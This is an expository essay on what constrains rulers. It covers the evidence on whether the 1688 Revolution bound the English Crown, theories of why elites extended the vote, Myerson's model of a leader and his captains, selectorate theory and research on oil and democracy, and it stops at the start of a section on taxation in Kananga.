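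Nobody voluntarily made long-term loans to the Stuarts, so there is no earlier rate to compare with William's. The change was that such loans became available. Long-term debt was zero until 1693 and reached almost £30 million by 1715. The interest rate on it fell from 13.5 percent in 1694 to 8.5 percent in 1699, while short-term rates fell from 10 percent to between 7 and 9. The new availability of long-term loans is a good answer to the complaint that rates fell too slowly, but it also makes North and Weingast's own evidence from falling rates less important.

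Newer evidence suggests that borrowers other than the Crown had little trouble getting credit before 1688. In *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, Sussman (2022) used the account books of the Corporation of London, the city's government, to work out the interest rate it paid between 1638 and 1683. The rate fell by 3.5 percentage points over the century and reached 4 percent in 1680, about the same as in Amsterdam. After the Revolution, London's rates rose above Amsterdam's and stayed there until the 1730s. The economic historian Stephen Quinn has argued that heavy borrowing by the national government helped push them up.

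The Corporation defaulted in 1683, so it was riskier than its low interest rate implied. Still, Londoners were evidently willing to lend to one another at low rates under Charles II, which undermines the idea that contracts in general were insecure before 1688. It doesn't show that the Stuarts were reliable borrowers, because Charles had stopped paying his own lenders only eight years before the city could borrow at 4 percent.

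### Land, roads and rivers

North and Weingast thought the settlement had also made private property safer. The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this in 1996 with data on assets that English charities held between 1540 and 1837, including land, houses and private bonds. He reasoned that people will pay less for an asset the king might seize.

Suppose a field earns £5 a year and buyers want a return of 5 percent. If the field is safe, they will pay £100 for it. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that the king will take it, they need a return of about 7 percent and will pay only £71. Removing that danger in 1688 should have raised the price of the field by two-fifths.

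Clark found no such change in 1688 or during the Civil War. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, notes that rents in the Dutch province of Zeeland did fluctuate in wartime. This suggests that such figures can reveal insecurity where it exists.

Cox objects that a greedy king would probably not have gone after charities first. But charities presumably bought land in the same market as everyone else, so a general fear of confiscation should have lowered the prices they paid. Cox thinks the Stuarts mostly attacked Parliament's rights and seldom threatened their subjects' basic property, so he and Clark agree that an ordinary landowner had little to fear from the Crown even before the Revolution.

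Investors in roads and rivers had more to fear. Anybody who wanted to charge tolls on a road or make a river navigable needed legal permission, which both the Stuarts and Parliament could sell. The king might later sell a competing right to somebody else. The economic historian Dan Bogart found that investors completed about as much work on roads and rivers in the 15 years from 1695 to 1709 as in the 85 years before the Revolution. Average investment was £5,000 between 1660 and 1688 and £11,600 between 1689 and 1749.

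Cox uses a simple model to show how more secure rights could increase investment. A builder decides how much to spend on a road, knowing that the Crown will honour his rights with probability h. If his returns grow with the square root of what he spends, the most profitable amount to spend is proportional to h². Raising h from 0.7 to 1 therefore roughly doubles his spending.

Permission also became easier to get. Under Charles II and James II, at most 30 percent of attempts to pass a law succeeded, compared with 59 percent between 1701 and 1715. We can't tell from Bogart's figures how much of the new investment came from greater security and how much from a Parliament that met more often and got more done.

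Some investors became less secure after 1688. *Design and evolution in institutional development* (Murrell 2017) reports Bogart's finding that the East India Company's investment did not surge then and may have fallen. The company now depended on Parliament, so it had to worry about elections.

A new road also has to cross somebody's land. The historian Julian Hoppit thinks property became easier to transfer after 1688 more than it became safer. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* likewise argues that the Revolution helped the economy by removing vetoes that had blocked development. That may well have been good for growth, but a landowner who lost his veto had less protection against Parliament than before, which is nearly the opposite of what North and Weingast argued.

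### Looking for a break in 1688

Murrell studied a much wider range of data. He collected 58 yearly or ten-yearly series on English life, including wages, wheat prices, patents, crime and the number of books published. For each series, he tested every possible year as a break and chose the one that best divided the data into two periods with different averages. If the Revolution had transformed England, many of these breaks should have come soon after it.

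Half of the 58 breaks Murrell found came before 1688, although chance alone would have put only 16 there. Another 18 fell between 1688 and 1710, about as many as chance would produce. Of the 32 statistically significant breaks, 13 came before 1688. Murrell concluded that England changed gradually over a long period and that the Revolution was only one step in that change.

This is strong evidence against the view that 1688 transformed English society, but much weaker evidence about whether it bound the Crown. Many of the series overlap, since Murrell includes several measures of food prices and often counts both the level of a series and its growth rate. Others, such as beer consumption, have little bearing on this question. The series closest to government do break near the Revolution. Revenue from direct taxes jumped in 1689 and total revenue in 1692, while the number of estate acts, which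 let landowners reorganise family property, jumped in 1688.

Murrell's legal evidence bears more directly on the Crown. He checked each clause of the Bill of Rights of 1689 and the Act of Settlement of 1701, and found that most of the clauses that lasted repeated existing law, while many of those that made new law soon failed. For example, the Act of Settlement barred anyone with a paid post under the king from sitting in the Commons, but Parliament greatly weakened this rule within six years.

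Even the independence of judges was incomplete. William followed the rule against dismissing judges at will, but it became binding only in 1714, and until 1761 a new monarch could replace them. The rule covered only the three highest common-law courts in London, so it did not protect the Lord Chancellor, a minister whose court heard many property cases, or local magistrates, whom governments dismissed in large numbers as often after 1688 as before.

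Pincus and Robinson also find little new law in the settlement, but they agree with North and Weingast that the Revolution was a decisive turning point. A fourteenth-century statute had required kings to call Parliament every year, but kings had ignored it. After 1689 Parliament met every year. Its sessions lasted 112 days on average, almost twice as long as before, and each produced more than twice as many laws. In their view, the actual balance of power had changed, which let Parliament enforce long-standing rules.

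They disagree with North and Weingast's claim that this made government more predictable. Whigs and Tories fought bitterly and wanted different policies. A merchant no longer had to guess what the king would do without Parliament, but he couldn't be sure which party would win the next election.

### Money that Parliament could cut off

Cox offers the best explanation of why kings now obeyed old rules. He measured how much of each king's income Parliament could threaten to end. Let P be the king's permanent yearly revenue, T the revenue that Parliament could let lapse in n years, and r the discount rate. The threat, as a share of his total revenue, is:

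T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T)

William and Mary received about £2.9 million a year in their first years, and Cox counts about £0.7 million of this as permanent. He assumes that Parliament could stop the other £2.2 million, or 76 percent of the total, after a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that threat was equivalent to losing 69 percent of their income immediately. The same calculation for James II gives 7 percent, because he held most of his revenue for life and the rest for several years.

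| | Before the Revolution | After the Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue Parliament could cut off, as a share of Crown income | 7% (James II) | 69% (William and Mary) |
| New loans Parliament authorised each year, as a share of Crown income | 5% (1672–88) | 75% (1688–90), 46% (1699–1700) |
| Tax receipts | £1.5 million a year (1665–85) | more than double by 1695, triple by 1700 |

The 69 percent figure is an estimate of what Parliament could have withheld, though withholding that much during a war would have been reckless. Even with a heavy discount for that, William would still be much more dependent on Parliament than James was, because his figure is so much higher.

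War accounts for some of the increase in taxes and loans, but probably not all of it. Parliament authorised no larger a share of the Crown's loans during Charles II's war with the Dutch than in the peace that followed. It also kept authorising large loans in 1699 and 1700, after William's war with France ended.

Critics such as the historian Patrick O'Brien trace the important changes in taxation to the Civil War and the years after it. Cox accepts that Parliament had legal control of every tax by 1660, but replies that many modern dictators also have legislatures that control taxation on paper. Tax receipts gradually fell between 1665 and 1685, even though collection improved, then rose sharply after 1688. That timing is hard to explain if the important changes had already happened.

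### England, Spain and Portugal

Comparisons with Spain and Portugal suggest that English institutions had not been unusually good at restraining kings since the Middle Ages, and so that the Revolution had more to change. Between 1400 and 1600 the English Parliament never refused a king's request for a tax, while the Portuguese parliament refused two. In the 1540s and 1550s the English Crown cut the silver in its coins by 83 percent, which took wealth from everyone who held them. Spanish and Portuguese coins broadly kept their value in the same century.

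Around the time of the English Civil War, the Crown became more constrained in England than in Spain and Portugal. Forced loans nearly disappeared in England and became more common in Spain and Portugal. The parliament of Castile, the largest part of Spain, stopped meeting after 1664, and Portugal's stopped after 1698. Koyama cites this mid-century divergence as a reason to doubt that 1688 alone was decisive.

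This is a good reason to give the Civil War more of the credit. But the gains of the 1640s were not secure, as James II showed by how far he got without Parliament's cooperation. The Revolution seems to have made permanent a change that began forty years earlier and could have failed.

Spain also raises doubts about applying the English lesson elsewhere. In *Bounded Leviathan*, Irigoin and Grafe (2012) argue that using more force to collect taxes raises a ruler's revenue up to a point, then lowers it as collection becomes expensive and people resist. The Stuarts, as North and Weingast describe them, had passed that point, so restraining them could increase revenue. In Irigoin and Grafe's account, Spain had not reached it. The king's subjects had strong legal protections, and his trouble was getting different parts of the country to act together, which restraining him would not have solved.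 In the late eighteenth century, the British government raised two or three times as much revenue per head as Spain's.

Koyama's own explanation of 1688 is that the politically powerful finally agreed. He used data on 750 members of Parliament from around the Exclusion Crisis of 1679–81, when the Whigs tried to keep the Catholic James from inheriting the throne. The Tories had defended James's claim, but his pro-Catholic policies later drove many of them away, and their defection was decisive. Koyama thinks the settlement's main achievement was a stable coalition of Whigs and most Tories, who now broadly agreed on religion, foreign policy and the powers of the Crown.

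These data are better evidence of how James lost his throne than of why later kings kept their promises. Still, Koyama's account fits well with Weingast's theory that rulers respect limits when rival groups will join to defend those limits. It also fits Cox's theory, since Whigs and Tories both insisted on giving William money for only short periods.

There is good evidence that the settlement bound the Crown, but mainly in its dealings with Parliament over taxes, loans and spending. The claim that it made private property secure in England for the first time is probably wrong. The claim that it caused the Industrial Revolution, which began some seventy years later, goes well beyond what these studies can establish.

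### Whose interests the settlement served

North and Weingast write that Parliament "represented wealth holders". Most men could not vote, and large extensions of the vote came only in the nineteenth century. People outside Parliament gained from its control of the Crown when their interests happened to match those of its members.

The settlement's constraints often didn't keep taxes low. According to *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, an essay on the website LessWrong, the Stuarts had taken between 1.2 and 2.4 percent of national income, and their successors took 8 to 10 percent. Most of the money paid for wars with France. Parliament's control made taxpayers and lenders more willing to provide money, so the government raised several times as much even though it could no longer take what it liked.

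Poorer people paid a good deal of the tax that covered interest on government loans. The loans in North and Weingast's figures relied largely on taxes on goods, such as excises, import duties and a tax on coal. In the revenue data Murrell used, such indirect taxes raised about twice as much as direct taxes on average between 1655 and 1745. Landowners did accept higher direct taxes, and accepted them first, but a labourer who bought coal helped pay a bondholder's interest without having had a say in the loan or the tax.

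The settlement also left Parliament free to take property. According to the LessWrong essay, the Bill of Rights neither limited Parliament's power to confiscate property nor required it to compensate the owners. Parliament used this power to enclose common land, frequently after 1750. The essay quotes the economist Geoffrey Hodgson, who judges that property was fairly secure for a minority by the thirteenth century, but that the majority's legal rights were still insecure during the Industrial Revolution.

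Murrell finds that the settlement's most important lasting innovations concerned religion, and Catholics lost rights at once. The Bill of Rights barred Catholics from the throne and gave only Protestants the right to bear arms. The consequences were worst in Ireland, where most people were Catholic. William granted Irish land to his followers, and in 1704 the all-Protestant Irish Parliament banned Catholics from buying land.

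Parliament did not protect enslaved people in the colonies either. It upheld slavery and used tariffs to help the planters sell their crops. Under the Stuarts, a company with a royal charter had held a monopoly on English trade with Africa, including the slave trade. In 1698 Parliament opened that trade to any English merchant who paid a duty. Merchants had wanted this kind of limit on royal privilege, and it allowed many more of them to trade in enslaved people.

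## Sharing power with people who could overthrow the ruler

In 1831 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Over the next century Parliament gave the vote to nearly all adults, although its richer members could expect the new voters to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the rich in Britain and elsewhere extended the vote to prevent a revolution.

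Fear of revolution doesn't by itself explain why ruling elites extended the vote to the poor. They would have given up much less by handing out money until the danger passed. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor could foresee the payments ending, so a promise of money might not have been enough to prevent a revolution.

### Why the elite offers votes instead of money

The ruler in this theory is a rich elite, and the poor can threaten it only at certain times. In most years they may be too scattered to organise or have too much to lose. A recession can change that, as Acemoglu and Robinson point out in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, because people who are out of work give up less by revolting. When the recession ends, the threat fades and the elite no longer has a reason to pay them. If the poor have the vote by then, they can set the taxes themselves.

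Suppose a country has eight poor households that each earn 50 a year and two rich ones that each earn 300. People would hide their income if the tax rate were above 40 percent, so nobody would set a higher rate. If the government taxes everyone at 40 percent and shares the revenue equally, each poor household ends up with 70 and each rich one with 220. A revolt would succeed, but it would permanently destroy half the economy, leaving each poor household with 62.5 and the rich with nothing.

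With a discount factor of 0.9, a revolt is worth 625 to a poor household. A permanent right to set the tax is worth 700, so giving the poor the vote would prevent a revolt. The rich prefer paying the tax every year to losing everything, but they would much rather pay it only when they have to.

Let q be the chance that the poor can revolt in any later year. If the elite keeps power and pays the poor only in years when they can revolt, a poor household gets 70 this year and can expect 50 + 20q in each year after that. This is worth 520 + 180q in total, which is less than 625 if q is below about 0.58.

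| Chance of a threat in any later year | What occasional payments are worth to a poor household | What prevents a revolt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 538 | only the vote |
| 50% | 610 | only the vote |
| 60% | 628 | payments are enough |
| 90% | 682 | payments are enough |

More generally, write y for a poor household's income without help, g for what the highest workable tax would add to it, and z for its income after a revolt. With a discount factor of δ, payments fail and the vote succeeds when:

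y + g[1 − δ(1 − q)] < z ≤ y + g

Surprisingly, the theory implies that poor people who can revolt more often are less likely to get the vote. If they will be able to threaten a revolt again next year, they can expect the elite to pay them again then. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state before it became a real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

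The cutoff of 58 percent assumes that the elite never pays in a quiet year. The elite might pay in quiet years, however, if the poor would otherwise revolt at the next opportunity. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson allow for a promise to do so and find that it can replace the vote in more cases. The promise still fails when threats are rare, because the elite can keep its money for many quiet years and then grant the vote when the poor next become dangerous. In the example, a threat in about 15 percent of years is enough to make the elite keep paying, which makes the case for votes much narrower.

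The poor's expectations can also delay reform. Suppose the poor can revolt in 30 percent of years and expect to get the vote the next time they can revolt. Taking money now and waiting is then worth 666 to them, more than a revolt, so the elite is tempted to pay them and put off reform again. Contrary to the original theory, the elite therefore can't be certain to extend the vote at the first threat. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to their formal result under the original title.

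The theory also assumes that nobody can take the vote back. France gave all men the vote in 1848, but two years later new restrictions took it away from 2.8 million of them. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that excluding people becomes harder once they have formed parties. That is plausible, but it means that the vote protects people partly by helping them organise, which may take time.

Other simplifications are deliberate. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) write in their later book on the theory that they used Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically". For instance, the original model treats the poor as a single player, which leaves out how hard it is to coordinate a revolt.

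### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

As evidence that British reformers feared a revolution, Acemoglu and Robinson quoted Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought about the Reform Act of 1832: "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." Osborne's (2017) *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* showed that they had joined this to a remark Grey made on another occasion. Osborne also argued from the rest of the speech that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping electoral change, such as votes for all men. On that reading, Grey hoped a small reform would satisfy people who might otherwise demand a large one. This weakens the quotation as evidence, though Grey could easily have feared an uprising as well.

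The Swing riots are a better test than Grey's statements. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, landless farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money across much of southern and eastern England. In March 1831 the reform bill passed a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Grey wanted a larger majority, and the election that followed was in effect a referendum on the bill. The Whigs and Radicals, who supported it, won an average of 57 percent of the seats in each English constituency, up from 43 percent the year before.

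Aidt and Franck (*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, 2015) asked whether voters who had seen the riots first-hand were more likely to support reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared constituencies with similar voting records, electoral rules, populations and occupations. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the reformers' share of seats. When they instead matched constituencies with more than one riot nearby to similar ones with one or none, the reformers' share was about 14 points higher in the first group.

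Riots might have broken out mainly where voters already leaned towards one party. To account for this, Aidt and Franck predicted the number of riots near each constituency from the time it took to walk there from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots began near Sevenoaks and spread along the roads. This raised the estimate to 2.5 points per riot.

The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby. At 0.47 points per riot, these would account for about a third of the reformers' gains, although Aidt and Franck put it at about half. At 2.5 points per riot, they would account for 24 points, far more than the reformers gained. The larger estimate is also valid only if distance from Sevenoaks affected the vote solely through the riots. Constituencies near Sevenoaks differed from distant ones in other ways, and once Aidt and Franck control for latitude and longitude, distance predicts riots only weakly.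 *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* (Saiegh 2024) examines the gap between the two estimates.

The riots probably had some effect on how constituencies voted in 1831. They do not predict the vote in 1830, before most of the riots happened, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect in 1831. Voters seem to have responded to violence near their homes, but the size of the response is uncertain.

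The harder problem for Acemoglu and Robinson is that the rioters didn't get the vote. The Act gave it mainly to people with property worth at least £10 a year, and the electorate grew from 2 or 3 percent of the population to between 4 and 6 percent. In their model, such a limited reform can't commit the elite to anything, because the poor still can't outvote the rich. The riots may have frightened voters into supporting a reform that wasn't a promise to the rioters.

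A radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, offered a different explanation in November 1831, in an article that Osborne reprints. It compared the government to a rich man who owes each of twenty men a sovereign. He pays the five strongest and most influential in full, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away. The rich man resembles the ruler in Weingast's coordination game, who buys one group's support so that he can keep robbing another.

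The reform of 1867 fits the theory better. It followed riots in Hyde Park and made working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War must account for some of the increase. Acemoglu and Robinson think British women gained the vote mostly because social attitudes had changed, so they don't claim that fear explains every extension of the vote.

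### Peasant seats in Russia

Testing the prediction that frequent threats bring fewer rights requires data on how often people rebelled in the years before a reform. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, found such data for imperial Russia. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created elected district assemblies (zemstva) that could raise taxes and spend them on schools and healthcare. The law fixed the number of seats for peasants, rural landowners and urban property owners in each of 365 districts. The peasants' share averaged 41 percent and ranged from 15 to 69 percent.

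For each district, Dower and colleagues calculated the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which peasants caused a recorded disturbance. They compared a fairly quiet district, at the 25th percentile for unrest, with a fairly restless one, at the 75th. After allowing for population, soil and distance from Moscow, they found that the peasants' share of seats was about one percentage point lower in the restless district.

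The true difference could be larger, because the archives miss many disturbances and include some that threatened nobody. Dower and colleagues therefore predicted unrest from the share of serfs in each district in 1858, since serfs rebelled more than other peasants. With this method, the same increase in unrest cut the peasants' share from 48.3 to 38.5 percent.

That estimate is doubtful if serfdom also affected seats in ways unrelated to unrest. Serfs lived on nobles' estates, and the number of seats depended partly on property, so nobles in those districts might have received more seats even if the serfs had been peaceful. But Dower and colleagues got broadly similar results when they predicted unrest from religious divisions instead, which makes this explanation less likely.

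Peasants got fewer seats where they had rebelled more often, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts and most rival theories do not. The evidence gave less support to their explanation. If the elite gives people either power or benefits such as schools, unrest should do more to win those benefits where people have no power. Dower and colleagues instead found that unrest had a more negative relationship with the growth of rural schools in districts that had no zemstvo.

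The government may have been afraid to give seats to peasants who rebelled. In Solikamsk, one of the most turbulent districts, officials gave landed nobles more seats than there were eligible nobles to fill them. In two peaceful districts of Kazan province with similar numbers of nobles, officials let peasants dominate.

### An elite that gains from wider voting

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, accept that a latent threat of violence helped bring about reform in Britain, but doubt that it was serious enough to persuade the elite on its own. They argue that many members of the elite could gain from extending the vote because it would improve how the government spent money. When there are few voters, politicians can win elections by giving favours to just over half of them. As the number of voters grows, these favours become too small to win votes,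 and politicians do better by offering services that everyone can use.

Suppose a town has 100 residents, of whom ten can vote, and a budget of 100. It could spend the budget on a sewer worth 12 to each resident. A politician who promises the sewer will lose to one who promises to divide the money among six of the voters, since each of the six would get nearly 17. Over many elections, a voter who is as likely as any other to be among the six gets 10 on average. He would be better off if the town chose the sewer every time, but he can't bring that about with his vote alone.

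If all 100 residents can vote, a politician needs 51 votes and can offer each of those voters less than 2, so a promise to build the sewer easily beats those offers. The original voters therefore gain by sharing the vote, even if they neither care about the other 90 residents nor fear them.

This account suits a country with fast-growing cities, where sewers and clean water were becoming more valuable. It also assumes that the new voters wanted sewers more than they wanted the rich voters' money. Many rich people in Britain doubted that. Lord Elcho, who opposed the reform of 1867, warned that democracy would enable "the poor to tax the rich". The theory also doesn't explain why voters near the riots were more likely to turn to the Whigs in 1831. It may better explain why the Whigs wanted to enfranchise property owners and give seats to industrial cities long before the riots began.

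Both theories assume that the people in power share it on purpose. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that in more than two-thirds of them, rulers were trying to prevent democracy but made errors that weakened their hold on power. Deliberate choice could help explain at most about a third. In contrast, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats systematically led to pre-emptive reform in Europe and Africa. Both findings can be right, because a threat can make reform more likely even if most rulers who lose power never meant to share it.

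### Supporters who can bring down their leader

A ruler also has to worry about the people who fight for him. They help him because they expect a reward, but once he has won, he may prefer to keep the money. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asked how such a leader could get anyone to support him.

In Myerson's model, the ruler of an island collects an income of R a year. Challengers arrive at random, λ of them a year on average, and he must defeat each one to stay in power. He relies on captains who bring troops. If he has n captains and his rival has m, his chance of winning is:

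p = nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ)

Here s measures how much a larger force improves his chances. Fighting costs each captain c. If r is the yearly discount rate, a captain will fight only if the leader promises him at least c(r + λ)/p a year for as long as the leader rules. If the leader pays each captain y, his own position between battles is worth:

(R − ny)/(r + λ − λp)

Suppose that R = 100, c = 8, s = 1.5 and r = 0.05, and that a challenger with 10 captains arrives every five years on average. A leader with 20 captains wins 74 percent of his battles and must pay each captain 2.71 a year. The table shows his options after a victory.

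| What the leader does | Captains in the next battle | Chance of winning it | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays all 20 | 20 | 74% | 449 |
| Cheats 7, and the other 13 don't find out | 13 | 60% | 496 |
| Cheats one, and they all find out and desert him | 0 | 0% | 400 |

If each captain deals with the leader separately, the leader gains by cheating seven of them. Captains who foresee this won't trust him, so he can't keep an army of 20. A smaller army would lose more often, so its captains would demand higher pay, and he would be tempted to cheat some of them too. With these numbers, he can't recruit anyone. If fighting cost the captains half as much, he could keep an army. But Myerson proves that a leader who deals with his captains separately would always do better with a larger army than he can credibly promise to pay.

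Myerson's solution is a court where the captains regularly meet. A captain whom the leader has cheated can complain to the others, and they may suspect cheating even if he is simply absent. If they all refuse to fight, the leader can keep the whole 100 a year, but only until the next challenger arrives. That is worth less to him than paying everyone, so he pays them. Like the rulers who helped merchants form guilds, he gains by letting people organise against him.

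This protects the captains but not the farmers whose taxes pay them. Myerson describes the agreement as a contract between a leader and his active supporters, not the general population. If anything, a loyal army makes it harder for the farmers to overthrow the leader. The farmers might gain if some of the captains depend on them. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) points out that national leaders usually impose their authority on communities that may already have leaders accountable to local people. A ruler who needs those local leaders has a reason not to ruin their villages.

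To restrain a ruler, a court must also be able to overthrow him. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, which makes them potential challengers. A council of elderly advisers who control no troops or ministries may hear every complaint but be unable to act on any of them.

### Rulers who need many supporters

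Selectorate theory offers a reason why a ruler who cares only about his supporters might still help everyone else. Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival*. They call the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power his winning coalition. The selectorate is the larger group he can choose them from, such as all the members of a ruling party.

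Suppose a ruler of 1,000 people has 100 to spend, either on gifts for his supporters or on a harbour worth 2 to every subject. If he needs ten supporters, he can give them 10 each, which they prefer to the harbour. If he needs 100, he can give them only 1 each, so he builds the harbour. The other 900 people can use it too, although he doesn't need their support. Lizzeri and Persico expected the same effect from giving more people the vote.

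A larger selectorate lets the ruler keep more for himself. A supporter who helps a rival to power can't be sure that the rival will go on needing him. If the rival will choose his ten lasting supporters from a pool of 20, each person in the pool has a one-in-two chance. If the pool has 1,000 people, the chance is one in a hundred, so supporters will stay with the present ruler for much less. Everyone else should therefore fare worst under a government with a small coalition and a large selectorate, such as a dictatorship that holds rigged elections.

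Myerson's model suggests a limit to this advantage. If a leader could replace his captains at no cost, he would have no reason to pay them, so none would fight for him. A leader may therefore spend little to keep supporters who are easy to replace, but he will struggle to recruit them before he has won.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that governments with larger winning coalitions provided more public goods. But democracies usually have large coalitions, so the cause might be something else about democracy, such as a free press. To separate the effect of coalition size from that of other democratic features, they controlled for the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size did not predict.

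Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this method attributes to coalition size every effect it shares with democracy. Suppose coalition size has no effect on school spending, each point of democracy raises spending by 10, and countries whose coalitions are one unit larger score 0.8 points higher on democracy. An ordinary regression that includes both variables would correctly estimate the effect of coalition size as zero, but the book's method would estimate it as 8. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself, many of the book's results no longer held.

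In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but defended the theory. They ran new tests that controlled directly for other elements of democracy. Coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 measures of public goods and private benefits.

The reply answers the statistical objection but leaves a measurement problem. Nobody can count how many supporters a ruler needs, so researchers estimate the number largely from ratings of how openly and competitively a country chooses its leaders. Standard democracy scores use much the same ratings. The evidence that governments chosen openly and competitively provide more public goods is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so because they need more supporters.

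If selectorate theory correctly explains why the ruler provides these benefits, they can also disappear. A ruler who built the harbour because he needed 100 supporters would go back to giving gifts if he needed only ten, for instance because machines had replaced most of his soldiers.

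## What happens when the ruler does not need the subjects

A ruler who replaces his soldiers with machines may still need people to grow crops, pay taxes and run the courts. Most of the mechanisms described so far rely on such a need. Olson's bandit leaves farmers their seed because he wants the next harvest. William III listened to Parliament because it controlled most of his income, and Myerson's leader pays his captains because he can't fight without them. A ruler who needed nothing from his subjects might still fear a revolt or care about their welfare, but he would lose most of his other reasons for restraint.

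### Extra income and replacement

A ruler can do without his subjects if he has money from elsewhere, or if something else can do their work. The two cases have quite different effects. In the earlier example, the ruler could collect 30 a year in tax, or seize 100 now and get only 5 a year afterwards. The table adds a ruler who also receives 200 a year from oil, and one who has no oil but owns machines that can work the land he seizes.

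| The ruler's position | Each year with restraint | Year of seizure | Each later year | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on taxes | 30 | 100 | 5 | 0.74 |
| Also has oil | 230 | 300 | 205 | 0.74 |
| Has machines to work the land | 30 | 100 | 40 | none is high enough |

A ruler who only wants as much money as possible has no more reason to rob his farmers when he also has oil. He gets the oil money either way, so robbing them still costs him their future taxes. If machines can replace the farmers, he gains by seizing the land, however patient he is. According to Barzel, English kings were in a similar position once Italians could replace the Jewish moneylenders.

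Oil can weaken subjects' power over their ruler. By Cox's measure, Parliament's threat to stop its grants was equivalent to an immediate loss of 69 percent of William and Mary's income. If they had also owned an oil field that brought in £10 million a year, that figure would have been about 16 percent. A ruler with oil can also hire more police, buy off critics, or afford to ruin an industry whose owners he distrusts.

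### The dispute over oil and democracy

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income from abroad, such as oil sales, instead of taxing its own people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such governments are less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of national income, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier, he estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowers a country's score by 1.5 points.

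Reliance on other minerals had a similar effect, but reliance on food and other farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because an oil well employs few people and its profits go largely to the state, while farming employs many people and mostly pays private growers. The estimated effect was also larger in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per head was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

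Ross then tested possible explanations for the relationship. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent, so lighter taxes seem to explain only a small part of it. Allowing for government spending reduced the effect by 7 percent. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, though some of that spending may have been aimed at foreign enemies.

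The relationship itself could be misleading, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much more than oil. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with itself over time. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used a method of this kind.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil kept countries from becoming democratic. For each of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they plotted democracy against resource wealth over time. As resource wealth rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight countries and to rise in 19. The rest showed no clear pattern.

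Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They pointed out that studying only countries with oil can't show what would have happened without it. Oil producers became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries changed much more.

They also argued that the effect should have begun only recently. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. The table shows the yearly chance of a transition to democracy before and after 1980. Major producers are countries with oil income above $500 a person.

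| Period | Countries below $100 of oil income a person | Countries above $100 | Major producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

The reply gives a good reason why a recent effect could be missed in two centuries of data. It also supports the idea that a ruler's dependence on subjects matters, since oil seems to have protected dictators only once they controlled the money. The size of the effect is much less certain. In one of the reply's models, a rise in oil income of about $2,600 a person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. There were also no data to test whether nationalisation was the cause.

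A ruler can score low on democracy without robbing his subjects. Rulers with oil often tax people lightly and spend generously on them, and Ross thinks this is one of the ways they avoid demands for a say in government. The evidence suggests that subjects can lose influence when a ruler has outside income. There is much weaker evidence on whether he then takes their property, and in the simple example above, oil gave him no new reason to take it.

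### Do taxes lead people to make demands?

If taxes give people influence, one reason may be that taxpayers watch their government more closely. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) tested this in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, using a property tax collection campaign randomly assigned across 356 neighbourhoods. For most residents, the campaign was the first time the state had registered them or asked them to pay a formal tax.

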